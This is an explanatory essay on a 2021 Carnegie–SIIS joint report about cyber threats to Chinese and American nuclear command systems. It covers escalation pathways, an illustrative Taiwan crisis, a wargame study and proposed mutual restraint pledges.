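# Levite, Lyu, Perkovich and coauthors on cyber threats to Chinese and American nuclear command systems

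## The 2021 report, its authors and the nuclear relationship it describes

In April 2021 two think tanks, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), published *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, a joint working paper on cyber threats to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 systems warn a government of nuclear attack, inform its leaders and carry their orders to the nuclear forces. Levite, Lyu and colleagues (2021) argue that Chinese or American hackers who got into the other country's NC3, even just to spy, could set off an escalation that neither government wanted. They also discuss steps the two governments might take, separately or together, to make this less likely.

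Almost everything about nuclear command systems and offensive hacking is secret. Even within one government, the people who work on one seldom talk to the people who work on the other, and senior leaders may not know that the two jobs can interfere with each other. Levite and colleagues saw no meaningful discussion of cybersecurity between Beijing and Washington in 2021. They therefore worked only from public sources and tried to give officials in both capitals the same unclassified account of the problem, in English and in Chinese. An official could then raise a point from the paper without presenting it as a government position.

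That choice limits what the paper can show. Levite and colleagues write that they do not know the details of either country's ability to attack the other's NC3 or defend its own. Their argument is about incentives and perceptions and includes no technical assessment of how easily anyone could break into a given system.

### The authors and their dialogue

From 2002 to 2007 Ariel (Eli) Levite, the first-named author, was a deputy head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for policy, and he also headed the arms control bureau in Israel's defense ministry, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Ariel (Eli) Levite*. He joined Carnegie in 2008 and is a nonresident senior fellow there. George Perkovich was Carnegie's vice president for studies and oversaw its nuclear and technology programs. Lyu Jinghua, the third author from Carnegie's team, is a retired colonel of the People's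 Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Until 2016 Lyu worked in a center on defense relations with the United States at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, according to the Carnegie profile *Lyu Jinghua*.

The other four authors made up the Chinese team. Lu Chuanying directed the SIIS research center on cyberspace governance, and Xu Manshu was a senior fellow there. Li Bin, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua University, had earlier been a senior fellow at Carnegie. Yang Fan was deputy director of a center for international cyberspace law at Xiamen University. Five of the seven authors are Chinese, including one on Carnegie's team.

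The Carnegie team also consulted retired generals Robert Schmidle, a former deputy commander of U.S. Cyber Command, and John Davis, who had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon. The Chinese team consulted current and former scholars of the PLA's National Defense University and two researchers from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. When Levite and colleagues write that "U.S. experts" or "Chinese experts" held some view, they mean people from these groups. They rarely name who held a view, so readers cannot tell how many on either side shared it.

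This exchange was a Track 2 dialogue, in which unofficial experts from different countries talk, often with their governments' knowledge. The experts first sounded out both governments and went ahead once they had assurances that the research would be welcome, though neither government promised to endorse the findings. The project began in 2017. Its working group met in Washington that March and in Beijing in June 2017, October 2018 and November 2019. There were also two larger seminars, in Shanghai in January 2018 and in Beijing in March 2019, and more than ten online. The work took four years according to a foreword by Chen Dongxiao, the president of SIIS, but three according to Carnegie's web edition, which appears under the names of Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021).

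Chen also writes that the teams translated and checked the text word by word, but small differences remain. In the English summary, China wants Washington to acknowledge that it has "superior" cyber capabilities. The Chinese edition, *关于中美建立网络-核指挥、控制与通信系统稳定性的报告*, uses 强大 ("powerful"), a weaker term.

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, paid for Carnegie's part of the work. The China-United States Exchange Foundation, based in Hong Kong, supported SIIS. Chen thanks the Hong Kong foundation in the English foreword but not in the Chinese one.

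### What NC3 consists of

Levite and colleagues define NC3 broadly, as all the information and telecommunications equipment that supports nuclear operations and helps leaders make decisions about nuclear weapons. They include auxiliary systems such as power supplies, because the rest cannot work without them.

In a simple nuclear command chain, a satellite or radar detects what may be a missile launch. A communications link carries the data to a command center, where officers judge whether the signal is real. They brief the national leader, who decides what to do. Other links carry the order to a missile unit, which has to be sure that the order is genuine. The chain must also prevent any launch that the leader has not ordered. The paper's list of functions begins with exclusive control over all nuclear forces at all times, and later includes maintenance, secrecy and the ability to withstand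 sabotage.

Hackers can copy information from the chain, which is cyber espionage. They can also alter the data or cut a link so that nothing gets through, both of which are cyber attacks. Working out who was responsible is called attribution, and it is slow and uncertain even in peacetime.

The boundary of NC3 is hard to draw for two reasons. First, some of its satellites, radars and networks are dual-use, meaning they serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Specialists call this overlap entanglement, and it means that an operation against one kind of force can affect the other or seem to threaten it. Second, China and the United States have no agreed list of what belongs to "core" NC3, the term Levite and colleagues use for the parts a state regards as essential to controlling its nuclear weapons.

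### Two different fears

Chinese experts worry most about a disarming first strike. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, which is hard to guarantee with a small arsenal. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese technical expert, explains this reasoning. An American strike would destroy most of China's weapons on the ground, and so few missiles would survive that the United States would need only a small number of interceptors to stop them. China at first protected its weapons by keeping their number secret. As American detection improved, China turned to mobile missiles and submarines, and the United States worked on ways to track them. Cyber operations add another danger because they could stop the launch order from reaching the missiles that survive.

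This fear has some basis in what the American side says about its own plans. Levite and colleagues judge that if the United States thought it necessary to attack China's retaliatory forces in a war over an ally, it would probably begin with cyber and conventional attacks, and might turn to nuclear strikes in the most extreme circumstances. Such "damage limitation" would be meant to buy time for American and allied conventional forces.

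American officials chiefly fear that China will use force in territorial disputes with its neighbors, several of them American allies or partners, and that its growing cyber, conventional and nuclear forces are meant to keep the United States from coming to their aid. A Chinese nuclear first strike worries them less, because China's arsenal was far too small for one, but they doubt China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which nobody can verify.

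The United States bases its policy toward Russia on mutual vulnerability, in which each side accepts that it cannot escape the other's nuclear retaliation. It has not done so with China. One reason is that American allies worry Washington would hesitate to defend them if Chinese missiles could destroy American cities. Another, which the Brookings essay discusses, is the suspicion that China would use its conventional forces more boldly if it were sure of its nuclear deterrent. Chinese scholars find the American position contradictory because, in their view, the United States invites China to talks on strategic stability while building defenses, most recently the Golden Dome missile shield, that would undermine China's ability to retaliate.

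Part of the problem is that the two governments have no common definition of "strategic stability." Levite and colleagues propose that it means neither country would start a war against the other or its allies, and if war came anyway, neither would think a first strike on the other's strategic forces feasible. The first condition addresses the American worry and the second the Chinese one. Chinese scholars fall into two schools. One defines stability in terms of the whole relationship, with nuclear weapons as only one factor. The other, closer to the original Western theory, judges it by whether either side has much incentive to launch a nuclear attack or to race for more weapons.

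The paper outlines a bargain between these positions. Washington could acknowledge that it cannot escape Chinese retaliation, but it would be willing to limit military competition only if Beijing did not change borders by force. Perkovich (2022), in *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability*, went further and urged the United States to acknowledge mutual vulnerability as a fact. He also observed that neither government had defined mutual vulnerability or strategic stability. An American acknowledgment might not settle much, because some Chinese observers quoted in the 2021 paper reject mutually assured destruction, the Cold War form of the idea, as an aggressive way of thinking that does not fit China's policy of minimal deterrence.

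### Whether trust or action comes first

The two sides also disagreed about where to begin. American officials generally prefer to break a dispute into concrete issues and tackle the most urgent ones, because they think trust grows out of what each side does. Chinese officials hold that the two countries must settle their doubts about each other's intentions before they can make progress on specific issues.

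On cyber issues, each side set a precondition. American experts wanted China to admit that it had offensive cyber capabilities and to explain its doctrine for using them. They took Chinese silence as a sign of bad faith, or of weak political control over the military's hackers. The Chinese wanted the United States to acknowledge its own superiority and the threat that its cyber strategy could pose to China's second-strike capability. They saw a request for details about capabilities, coming from a stronger country they did not trust, as another form of spying. They also pointed to a military working group on cybersecurity, set up in 2013, which collapsed after the United States indicted five Chinese officers.

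Perkovich calls the general difficulty a chicken-and-egg problem because each government wants to know the terms of a dialogue before agreeing to it, but only a dialogue could establish the terms. He puts much of the blame on Washington, which had proposed talks for decades without offering anything that might make Chinese leaders want them.

The history in the Brookings essay complicates the contrast between the two approaches. In the early 1990s China took the first concrete step by showing American nuclear scientists around its weapons laboratory and test site. The United States had indicated that it would reciprocate with an invitation to its Nevada test site, but then refused. The two countries' weapons laboratories began an exchange in the mid-1990s, but it ended after the Cox Report, a 1999 congressional inquiry, accused China of stealing American warhead designs. This is the Chinese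 account, and American organizers complain that their Chinese counterparts show too little initiative. Still, it suggests that China's demand for trust first comes partly from experience, and not just from its negotiating style.

Levite and colleagues describe the result as a security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes for its own safety look threatening to the other. Perkovich and Levite used the same term that month in a Defense One op-ed, *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021). They argued that both governments feel tempted to use cyber tools for warning and for an early advantage in a crisis.

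### The nuclear balance since 2021

Some of the paper's premises are out of date because China's nuclear arsenal has kept growing since 2021. Levite and colleagues did not give a count of Chinese warheads. They noted that the United States and Russia together held more than 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons, and that American officials saw China's arsenal growing fast. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2024), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024*, estimated that China had roughly 500 warheads in January 2024. Choi (2026), in *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*, reported that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's figure for 2026 is 620. Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, writes that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019. Together, these figures imply that China had at most about 310 warheads in 2019 and, since the arsenal was growing,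 fewer than 500 when the paper came out.

The pace of future growth is less clear. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but in its December 2025 report it put the stockpile in the "low 600s through 2024" and noted a slower rate of production (quoted in Schneider 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*). Schneider distrusts such figures and cites the then head of U.S. Strategic Command, who said that China had outpaced every earlier American estimate. China's submarine force, which Levite and colleagues called modest, has also changed. The Pentagon estimates that China has replaced all its deployed JL-2 submarine missiles, which cannot reach the continental United States from waters near China, with the longer-range JL-3 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*).

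Readiness matters at least as much to the paper's argument as numbers. In 2021 China insisted that its forces stood much further from launch than American ones. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, still describes a low state of alert, with warheads and missiles stored separately until China prepares to strike. The Stockholm institute, however, thinks that China may be deploying more of its warheads. *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026), a study from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, examines whether China is moving toward "early warning counterstrike", which means launching in retaliation before the incoming missiles land. A force that launches on warning depends on satellites, radars and links that a hacker might disturb, and it has only minutes to question what they report, while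 a force that waits until after an attack has longer. The same study cautions against worst-case readings, describing it as possible but not necessarily likely that China has given up its no-first-use policy or seeks parity with the United States.

Levite and colleagues' other premise was that New START, the treaty covering American and Russian deployed strategic weapons, would limit both arsenals for at least five years after its extension in February 2021. The treaty expired in February 2026, and President Trump has said that the United States will not extend it, as The Wire China's *Why China’s Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World* (2026) reported. American planners had long sized their arsenal against Russia's. In 2022 Perkovich asked how anyone could persuade Russia and China to accept limits below the American total if those planners now wanted enough weapons to deter both countries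 together.

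## How hacking a nuclear command system could cause unintended escalation

Inadvertent escalation is escalation caused by deliberate acts that nobody meant to be escalatory. Levite and colleagues argue that hacking could cause it in five steps. States have strong reasons to break into each other's nuclear command systems. Whoever gets in to spy can usually attack as well. The victim cannot quickly tell who broke in, why, or what they affected. Because conventional and nuclear forces share some systems, the intruders may not know that they have touched a nuclear one. In the last and most disputed step, a government that fears losing its deterrent in a crisis feels pressure to act while it still can.

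James Acton, a co-director of Carnegie's nuclear policy program, had already explained much of how this could happen in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020). He described three new ways a state could wrongly conclude that its opponent was threatening its deterrent. The state could mistake espionage for an attack, malware meant for conventional forces could accidentally spread to nuclear systems, or the state could blame its opponent for a third party's actions.

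### Why a state would break in

The main reason to hack an adversary's NC3 is early warning. The intruding state might learn whether a nuclear strike was coming, and whether a nuclear alert was defensive or a preparation to attack. Acton points out that no practical number of high-resolution satellites in low orbit could watch one place continuously. An intruder in a command network might be able to follow mobile missiles continuously, provided their owner tracks them on that network.

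A state might also hack a rival's nuclear command system to deter it. If the rival's leaders were allowed to discover the intrusion, they might doubt that their weapons would work and avoid making nuclear threats. Even after fixing the flaw, they would worry about the next one. Levite and colleagues concede that this could sometimes work, and they see it as the reason governments are so reluctant to rule out such operations. They think the possible harm could far outweigh the benefit, but they have no evidence about how often either would occur.

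In the most extreme case, a state might try to stop the other from launching at all. Acton considers a permanent "kill switch" fanciful, because a country with enough time could find nonelectronic ways to send its orders. An attacker could at best hope for a "pause button", which would probably work better on some systems than on others. But a pause might give the attacker enough time to destroy missiles on the ground, so the victim has reason to fear even a temporary disruption.

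Spies and attackers need the same access to a network. "When you are in, you are in," a veteran cyber operator told Levite and colleagues. Analysts need time to work out what malware can do. Even if they establish that it only copies data, the intruder could use the same flaw to install something destructive until the defenders fix it. Copying data is itself threatening if the data show where the mobile missiles are. A state that finds an intruder in its network also knows that its defenses have failed, whereas it rarely learns whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite.

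### What the victim can find out

When something goes wrong in a nuclear command system, its operators must work out whether it is a malfunction, an accident or an attack. If it is an attack, they need to know who ordered it, why, and which systems it reached. Levite and colleagues write that even long investigations rarely answer all these questions with certainty.

When a state finds during a crisis that it has been hacked, the obvious suspect is its opponent. Acton gives an example from February 1998, when the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq and discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. Officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States.

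Some hackers deliberately pose as someone else, unlike those teenagers, who were not trying to frame Iraq. Levite and colleagues cite Russian hackers who took over Iranian hackers' tools and used them against organizations in at least thirty-five countries. They also cite the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, in which Russian malware carried forged traces of North Korean work. Investigators eventually saw through both deceptions, but leaders in a nuclear crisis might not have time to do so. A third state or a terrorist group could pose as China or the United States to set them against each other. Either country could also pose as a third party, or use proxies, when attacking the other. Acton thinks that doubts about the culprit might moderate the victim's response, though an intrusion that looked like the start of a disarming attack would add pressure for a stronger one.

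Suspicion of a hack could cause escalation even if no one has hacked the system. A good cyber attack may leave no trace, so a government that believes its opponent is very skilled could suspect one without any sign of it. When a radar falsely reports incoming missiles, the mistake becomes clear once none land, but no similar event would show that a suspected hack never happened. Operators may also prefer to blame hackers for a failure so that their superiors don't blame them.

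### Systems that serve both kinds of force

China may already use a single command system for its conventional and nuclear missiles, according to Levite and colleagues, and some of its long-range radars may support both. The United States is building a network to connect the sensors and communications of all its armed services, and defense officials have said it will be "intertwined" with its nuclear command system. An intruder who wants only information about conventional forces could therefore end up in a nuclear system. This is more likely because neither military tells the other which systems have a nuclear role.

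Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) that the danger of hacking a nuclear command network may depend on the network's structure. If the network relies on a few large hubs and is separate from conventional forces, attackers can be fairly sure what they would disable, and a deliberate first strike becomes more tempting. If the same hubs also serve conventional forces, the main risk is inadvertent escalation, because an enemy may attack them to weaken those forces. A network with many small nodes and many routes between them is much harder to disable. If conventional forces share it, the main risk is accidental nuclear use, because the network is so complex. Keeping such a network separate from conventional forces would be the safest option, but also the most expensive and least efficient.

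This complicates the 2021 paper's claim that a network with more nodes has more potential vulnerabilities. Extra nodes do give hackers more ways in, but each break-in then does less damage. According to Schneider, hacking one American warning sensor would achieve little because so many others overlap with it. The centers that combine the data are better targets, and Schneider worries most about hackers corrupting the data, because operators might then stop trusting anything the system reports.

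Schneider's argument consists of hypotheses from network theory, and nobody outside the two governments can check them against a real Chinese or American nuclear network. An attacker may not know the network's structure either. Even a resilient network does not help much in a crisis if the country's own leaders doubt its resilience. Acton similarly argues that fear of a disarming attack can cause escalation whether or not the attack would have worked.

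### Four scenarios, and an illustration

Levite and colleagues sort the dangerous situations into four types:

1. A state spies inside the core of the other's NC3, and the victim takes this as preparation for war and for an attack on its nuclear forces.
2. A state spies on a dual-use or supporting system, such as a warning radar or an electricity supply, perhaps without knowing of its nuclear role.
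3. A state attacks a dual-use or supporting system for conventional reasons, but the attack damages nuclear functions or seems intended to.
4. A government distrusts its opponent and fears that its own NC3 is vulnerable, so it overreacts, perhaps to a technical fault or a human error that it mistakes for a cyber attack.

The following invented crisis over Taiwan shows how spying on a dual-use system could go wrong. China masses forces opposite the island. American commanders want to locate China's conventional missiles, which could hit American ships and bases, so cyber operators break into the network that directs the missiles. The operators intend only to gather information about a conventional threat and do not know that the same network carries orders to nuclear missiles. Chinese commanders know that it does, but they have not noticed the intruder.

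Two days later, Chinese technicians find the malware. They now know that someone is inside a network the nuclear force depends on, but not who it is, whether the malware could block a launch order, or whether there is more of it elsewhere. The Americans do not know that the Chinese have found it.

Chinese leaders have to decide how to respond to the malware before the technicians finish their work. They know that the United States has used cyber operations against North Korea's missile program, and they suspect that it is preparing to do the same to China. They send their mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases to protect them. They don't mention the malware, because a complaint would show the Americans what China can detect and which network matters most.

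American satellites detect Chinese nuclear missiles leaving their bases in the middle of a crisis, and officials in Washington do not know why. The cyber operators do not realize that their intrusion has nuclear significance, and the analysts studying the satellite images may not know about the intrusion. Washington raises its alert level and tells the operators to find out more, so they go deeper into the same network. To Chinese officials, this appears to confirm that the United States is preparing to attack.

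The two governments could still avoid nuclear war at this point. The Chinese might guess correctly that the Americans were only spying, or one government might call the other. But each is now preparing for an attack that the other has not planned, even though neither meant to threaten the other's nuclear forces.

### Why NC3 is an exception

This seems to conflict with Levite and colleagues' claim that cyber operations "pose a lower risk of escalation" than human spies or physical weapons. They argue that hacking usually does less damage, that its effects are often temporary, and that because it is secret, the victim's leaders face no public pressure to respond. The evidence largely supports them. Jacquelyn Schneider reviews studies of past cyber conflicts, wargames and survey experiments, and finds no sign that cyber operations make crises more violent.

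However, there is no comparable record of attacks on NC3 systems, and the reasons for optimism apply less well to these systems. A ministry can spend months investigating a theft of its files, but a nuclear command may need its links to work in the next ten minutes, so knowing that the damage is temporary offers little reassurance. Secrecy still spares leaders public pressure, but it also leaves them uncertain about the attack.

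The two claims are compatible because they make different comparisons. Disabling a missile unit with malware may well be less provocative than bombing it, as Levite and colleagues say, but hacking the unit's command network is still far more dangerous than hacking a ministry. The low risk of ordinary cyber operations may even add to the danger if officials who have seen many of them end without escalation expect the same of an operation that touches NC3.

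### Whether fear would lead to nuclear use

Levite and colleagues list four possible consequences. The worst is nuclear conflict, which could start if a government decides it must use its weapons before it loses the ability to, or if a malfunction produces a false warning of attack. Someone might also use a weapon by accident or without permission, for instance because commanders could not withdraw launch authority they had delegated. A crisis might escalate in other ways, as in the Taiwan example. Over the longer term, both countries might lose confidence in their deterrents, build more weapons and adopt riskier procedures.

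Levite and coauthors warn that artificial intelligence (AI) in early warning and command systems would make them harder to understand, even for their own operators, and would make false alarms and mistaken accusations more likely. A government that has lost confidence in its NC3 might also turn to AI to help it analyze warnings and make decisions, which would add to these risks. Jacquelyn Schneider sees a benefit in AI that combines data from many sensors, because it can keep a warning system working after some sensors fail. But small manipulations of the data could make operators distrust the whole system. Officials and researchers have since proposed limits on AI in nuclear command.

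Other scholars doubt that fear of losing its nuclear weapons would make a state use them. In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (Atlantic Council, 2021), Kroenig and Massa call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma, because a leader whose nuclear forces are at risk can also negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional weapons or move the forces to safety. They argue that firing first at the United States would be the worst choice, because American forces would survive to retaliate. A limited strike would be little better, since a country with vulnerable forces could not credibly threaten to follow it with a larger one. They add that China keeps launch authority tightly centralized and has no robust early warning system.

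They also argue that sharing systems between nuclear and conventional forces can make war less likely. Sharing gives an attacker more targets to destroy and may persuade a cautious enemy to leave them all alone. Their historical evidence includes the Korean War, in which American nuclear-capable bombers fought Soviet pilots, the 1991 Gulf War, and the 1999 conflict in which India used nuclear-capable Mirage jets against Pakistani forces. None of these conflicts led to nuclear use.

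Kroenig and Massa argue well against the idea of a desperate all-out first strike, but Acton had described that as only the most extreme case. He thought a frightened state was more likely to use nuclear weapons in a limited way. In less extreme cases, he thought it might make nuclear threats or disperse its mobile missiles, which would make nuclear use more likely later. Kroenig and Massa themselves recommend dispersal, alerts and veiled nuclear threats as alternatives to firing first, but in the Taiwan example, dispersal is the step that alarms Washington.

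Kroenig and Massa's cases are also a poor match for hacking. Most involve aircraft or missiles, whose purpose becomes clear within minutes, while malware can sit in a network for months. The Gulf War is their only case in which an attacker wrecked a country's command system, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that nuclear powers have never fought a large war that would test the theory, and they find it plausible that alerts and delegated launch authority could cause an accident. Their point about China's early warning is also weaker if China is moving toward launching on warning.

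### A wargame with 580 players

With no real cases to study, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They divided 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims it. In the second, the neighbor invades, mobilizes its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Each team wrote a plan for each scenario.

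The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Teams in the first group had an exploit, meaning a way to hack the neighbor's NC3. Teams in the second learned that the neighbor had an exploit against them. The third group faced both conditions and the fourth faced neither. The researchers always described the exploit as likely to succeed and able to stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

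| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Had an exploit and was vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Had an exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Was vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams that had only a cyber vulnerability used nuclear weapons, which suggests that fear of losing one's weapons is not the main danger. Among players on those teams, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work. No team's plan gave fear of a cyber vulnerability as a reason for nuclear use.

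The teams with an exploit were more dangerous. In the second scenario, 82 percent of teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 percent of those that were also vulnerable. Just over 30 percent of teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. Forty-three teams planned to disable or destroy the neighbor's nuclear forces, and all but four of these plans included hacking its nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's own cyber weapons is a greater danger than fear of the enemy's.

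Fear did lead many vulnerable teams to plan to let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the neighbor successfully attacked the team's NC3, even without a nuclear attack. These plans support Levite and colleagues' warning about riskier procedures, although the game as a whole is evidence against a rush to strike first.

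Schneider and colleagues say the Carnegie paper concludes that a cyber attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would pressure the victim to use nuclear weapons. But the sentence they quote comes from Chen Dongxiao's foreword. In the body of the paper, such pressure is one of several possible outcomes.

A better defense of the paper is that the game left out the uncertainty on which the paper's argument depends. The researchers told players who had the exploit and what it could do, so nobody had to interpret unexplained malware during a crisis. Each scenario lasted only one move and had no live opponent, so two sides could not misread each other's responses the way they do in the Taiwan example. The game's two countries were also equally strong, whereas China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States.

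The finding about overconfidence has a weakness too, because the researchers had told players that the exploit would probably work. But they described the vulnerability in almost the same words, and players took it less seriously than the exploit. Some teams also invented an exploit, which suggests that they were already confident before the game.

The figures for nuclear use rest on only eight or nine teams, so the exact percentages mean little. The differences between the groups are more informative because the information each team received was assigned at random. But they cannot show how likely a real leader would be to use nuclear weapons. The players spent about three hours on an imaginary crisis. Seventy-one percent were American, the list of other nationalities does not include mainland China, and only 16 percent said they had nuclear expertise. A Chinese or American president would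 have different advisers and information and far more to lose, and it is hard to say whether that would make them more or less cautious than the players.

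## What the two countries could promise not to do, and why their experts disagreed

Levite and colleagues discuss four promises that China and the United States could make. They could stay out of each other's core NC3, let only their top leaders authorize an attack on the other's NC3, leave alone the satellites that matter most to NC3, and control third parties whose hacking might start or worsen a crisis. The two teams explored these promises and recorded where their experts disagreed, but did not jointly recommend them. They urged both governments to consider the promises now and adopt them gradually once relations allowed.

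All four promises are meant to prevent escalation that neither government wants. Levite and colleagues do not expect a promise to stop leaders who have already decided to fight a large war. They also see why a government might hesitate even in calmer times, since a public promise of restraint could look weak and leave the country unprepared if its opponent later chose war.

Others had made similar proposals before the 2021 paper. Scott Malcomson of the think tank New America, in an op-ed described in Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018), wanted the United States, Russia and China to start by agreeing not to disable each other's nuclear systems by hacking. A 2019 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called for American and Chinese self-restraint in cyber conflicts, and for discussion of rules on operations like the American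 effort to disable North Korean missile launches. The first promise in the 2021 paper is stricter than Malcomson's proposal because it would also rule out spying.

### Staying out of core NC3

Under this promise, neither country would hack into the other's core NC3, even just to copy information. Both could still collect intelligence on nuclear forces in other ways. They would also take extra care to keep malware aimed at other systems from spreading to the core. If a third party then broke in, the victim would have less reason to blame its main rival.

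The hard part is agreeing on what is off limits. Levite and colleagues give four versions of the promise, starting with the most ambitious, although their summary leaves out the fourth. They say little about how each version might fail, so the objections below are theirs only where attributed.

In the most ambitious version, the two governments would agree on a general description of core NC3. It might cover command posts, early-warning satellites and radars, nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, the links between them, and essential support such as power supplies. Neither side would have to name particular sites, but an American operator looking at a Chinese military network could not tell from the description whether that network carried nuclear orders. The governments would also have to decide whether to include dual-use systems. Including them would put much of each side's conventional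 command network off limits too, but otherwise the promise would not cover the systems where an intruder is most likely to reach something nuclear by mistake.

Alternatively, each government could give the other a list of some of its core systems, whether or not it got a list in return. A government that kept its list to itself would have to accept that the other might enter its core systems by accident without breaking the promise. An operator could use the list to see which networks to avoid, but the operator's military could also use it to choose targets in a war. That risk is serious for China, which has traditionally relied on secrecy to offset American advantages. A government could also abuse the list by adding conventional systems it wanted to protect. The safest list would name only things the other side already knows about, such as large radars, but it would leave the hidden links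 unprotected.

In the third version, which needs no description or list, both countries would try hard to avoid each other's core NC3. If one found an intruder there and traced it to the other, it would say so, and the other would have to withdraw at once or give a reassuring explanation. A wrongly accused country could help find the real culprit.

This would give the Chinese leaders in the Taiwan example an alternative to staying silent. But a notification would reveal the information they had stayed silent to protect, and the Americans could withdraw and return with a tool that the Chinese had not learned to spot. The Americans would also have to either admit to spying or leave quietly and deny it, and in either case the Chinese could not be sure that they had gone.

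Finally, the two governments could limit any of these promises to peacetime. The promises would then be easier to accept, because neither side would give up any wartime options, and they would still apply during a crisis. But wartime attacks depend on access gained in peacetime. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, observes that states have reasons to enter a rival's NC3 for intelligence in peacetime and to attack its nuclear forces in wartime. According to press reports, Israel planted malware on a Syrian official's computer months before it bombed a Syrian nuclear facility, and used it to disable air defenses on the day of the bombing. A military that expects to attack NC3 in a war would be tempted to break the promise in peacetime. If it kept the promise, its hackers would rush to gain access just as fighting began.

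### The case for and against

Chinese experts generally welcomed these options. They thought the United States was able and willing to attack China's dual-use command systems, and they took American policy as a sign that it would do so if war broke out. A promise to stay out of those systems would ease the pressure on China to build more nuclear weapons, diversify them and keep them on higher alert. The Chinese experts also suggested that China had little inclination to hack American NC3, because they doubted it could mount an equally effective attack.

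The best argument for their position, which Levite and colleagues leave implicit, is that the United States would benefit too. American officials worry about the growth of China's arsenal, and a force on higher alert is more likely to launch by mistake. The United States also has a much larger arsenal, so it can threaten retaliation without being able to block Chinese launch orders. But it is hard to say how much a promise about hacking would slow China's buildup, since American missile defenses give China another reason to expand.

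American experts mostly found the options inadvisable or impractical. They assumed that China would start any war, and they did not want to give up a way to limit China's ability to escalate with conventional or nuclear missiles. They feared that giving it up would weaken deterrence.

Their argument is strongest if China's conventional and nuclear missiles share a command network, though Levite and colleagues do not say this explicitly. A US promise to stay out of that network would also be a promise not to disrupt conventional missiles aimed at US ships and bases. China would then have a reason to mix its conventional and nuclear forces even more. The Chinese side would be giving up an attack that it said it doubted it could carry out well.

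The Americans also doubted that China would keep its word. In 2015 President Obama and President Xi agreed that neither country would steal intellectual property by hacking, and many Americans have since accused China of breaking the agreement. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order?*, Chinese military thinking blurs the line between peace and war and favors striking first in cyberspace, which makes it hard to see how new rules would take hold. But the article describes apparent interest within the PLA in cyber arms control, as China has become more aware of its vulnerability.

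Each side's position makes the other's harder to change. When American experts refuse to rule out hacking China's command systems, Chinese experts become more convinced that such attacks could be more effective than conventional or nuclear strikes alone and harder to detect.

### Why nobody could check

Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show that a country's hackers have stayed out of a network. A government may miss an intruder, or find one without knowing who sent it. To verify this more reliably, inspectors would need access to some of the most secret systems and units in both countries.

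The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* concludes that governments are unlikely to make such agreements if they cannot detect cheating. It adds that hacking techniques change so quickly that an agreement could be out of date almost immediately.

Both countries already discount each other's unverifiable assurances, as Americans do with China's no-first-use pledge. Most Chinese experts take little reassurance from the Pentagon's 2019 missile defense review, which relied on deterrence rather than interceptors to deal with China's long-range missiles.

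A promise that nobody can verify might still restrain the government that makes it, because officials could cite it when turning down an operation and the government would face diplomatic consequences if caught breaking it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), which came out of a dialogue between American and Russian experts, recommends that those two countries stay out of each other's NC3, even for spying, though it acknowledges that verification may be impossible. Levite and colleagues are more cautious and think the options are worth analyzing from time to time, even though American experts do not expect them to work.

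### Leaders, satellites and third parties

Under the second promise, only the authority that can order nuclear use could order a deliberate attack, by any means, on the other side's nuclear weapons or NC3 during a conflict. Levite and colleagues say that top leaders have always reserved this decision for themselves, but that it is unclear whether the rule covers hacking. The question had become more pressing because a 2018 presidential directive reportedly made it easier for American officials to approve offensive cyber operations below the level of "use of force." Americans also doubted how much control China's political leaders had over its hackers, which was another reason to settle the question.

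This promise would not take any weapon away from either side, and Levite and colleagues report no dispute over it. But as they word it in the body of the paper, it covers only intentional attacks, not spying or accidental damage. They also offer a broader version that would hold senior leaders accountable for what their cyber operators do to NC3, even without express approval.

They do not discuss a possible drawback. If both governments have said that only the president can approve such an attack, the victim of one can no longer hope that an overzealous officer launched it without approval.

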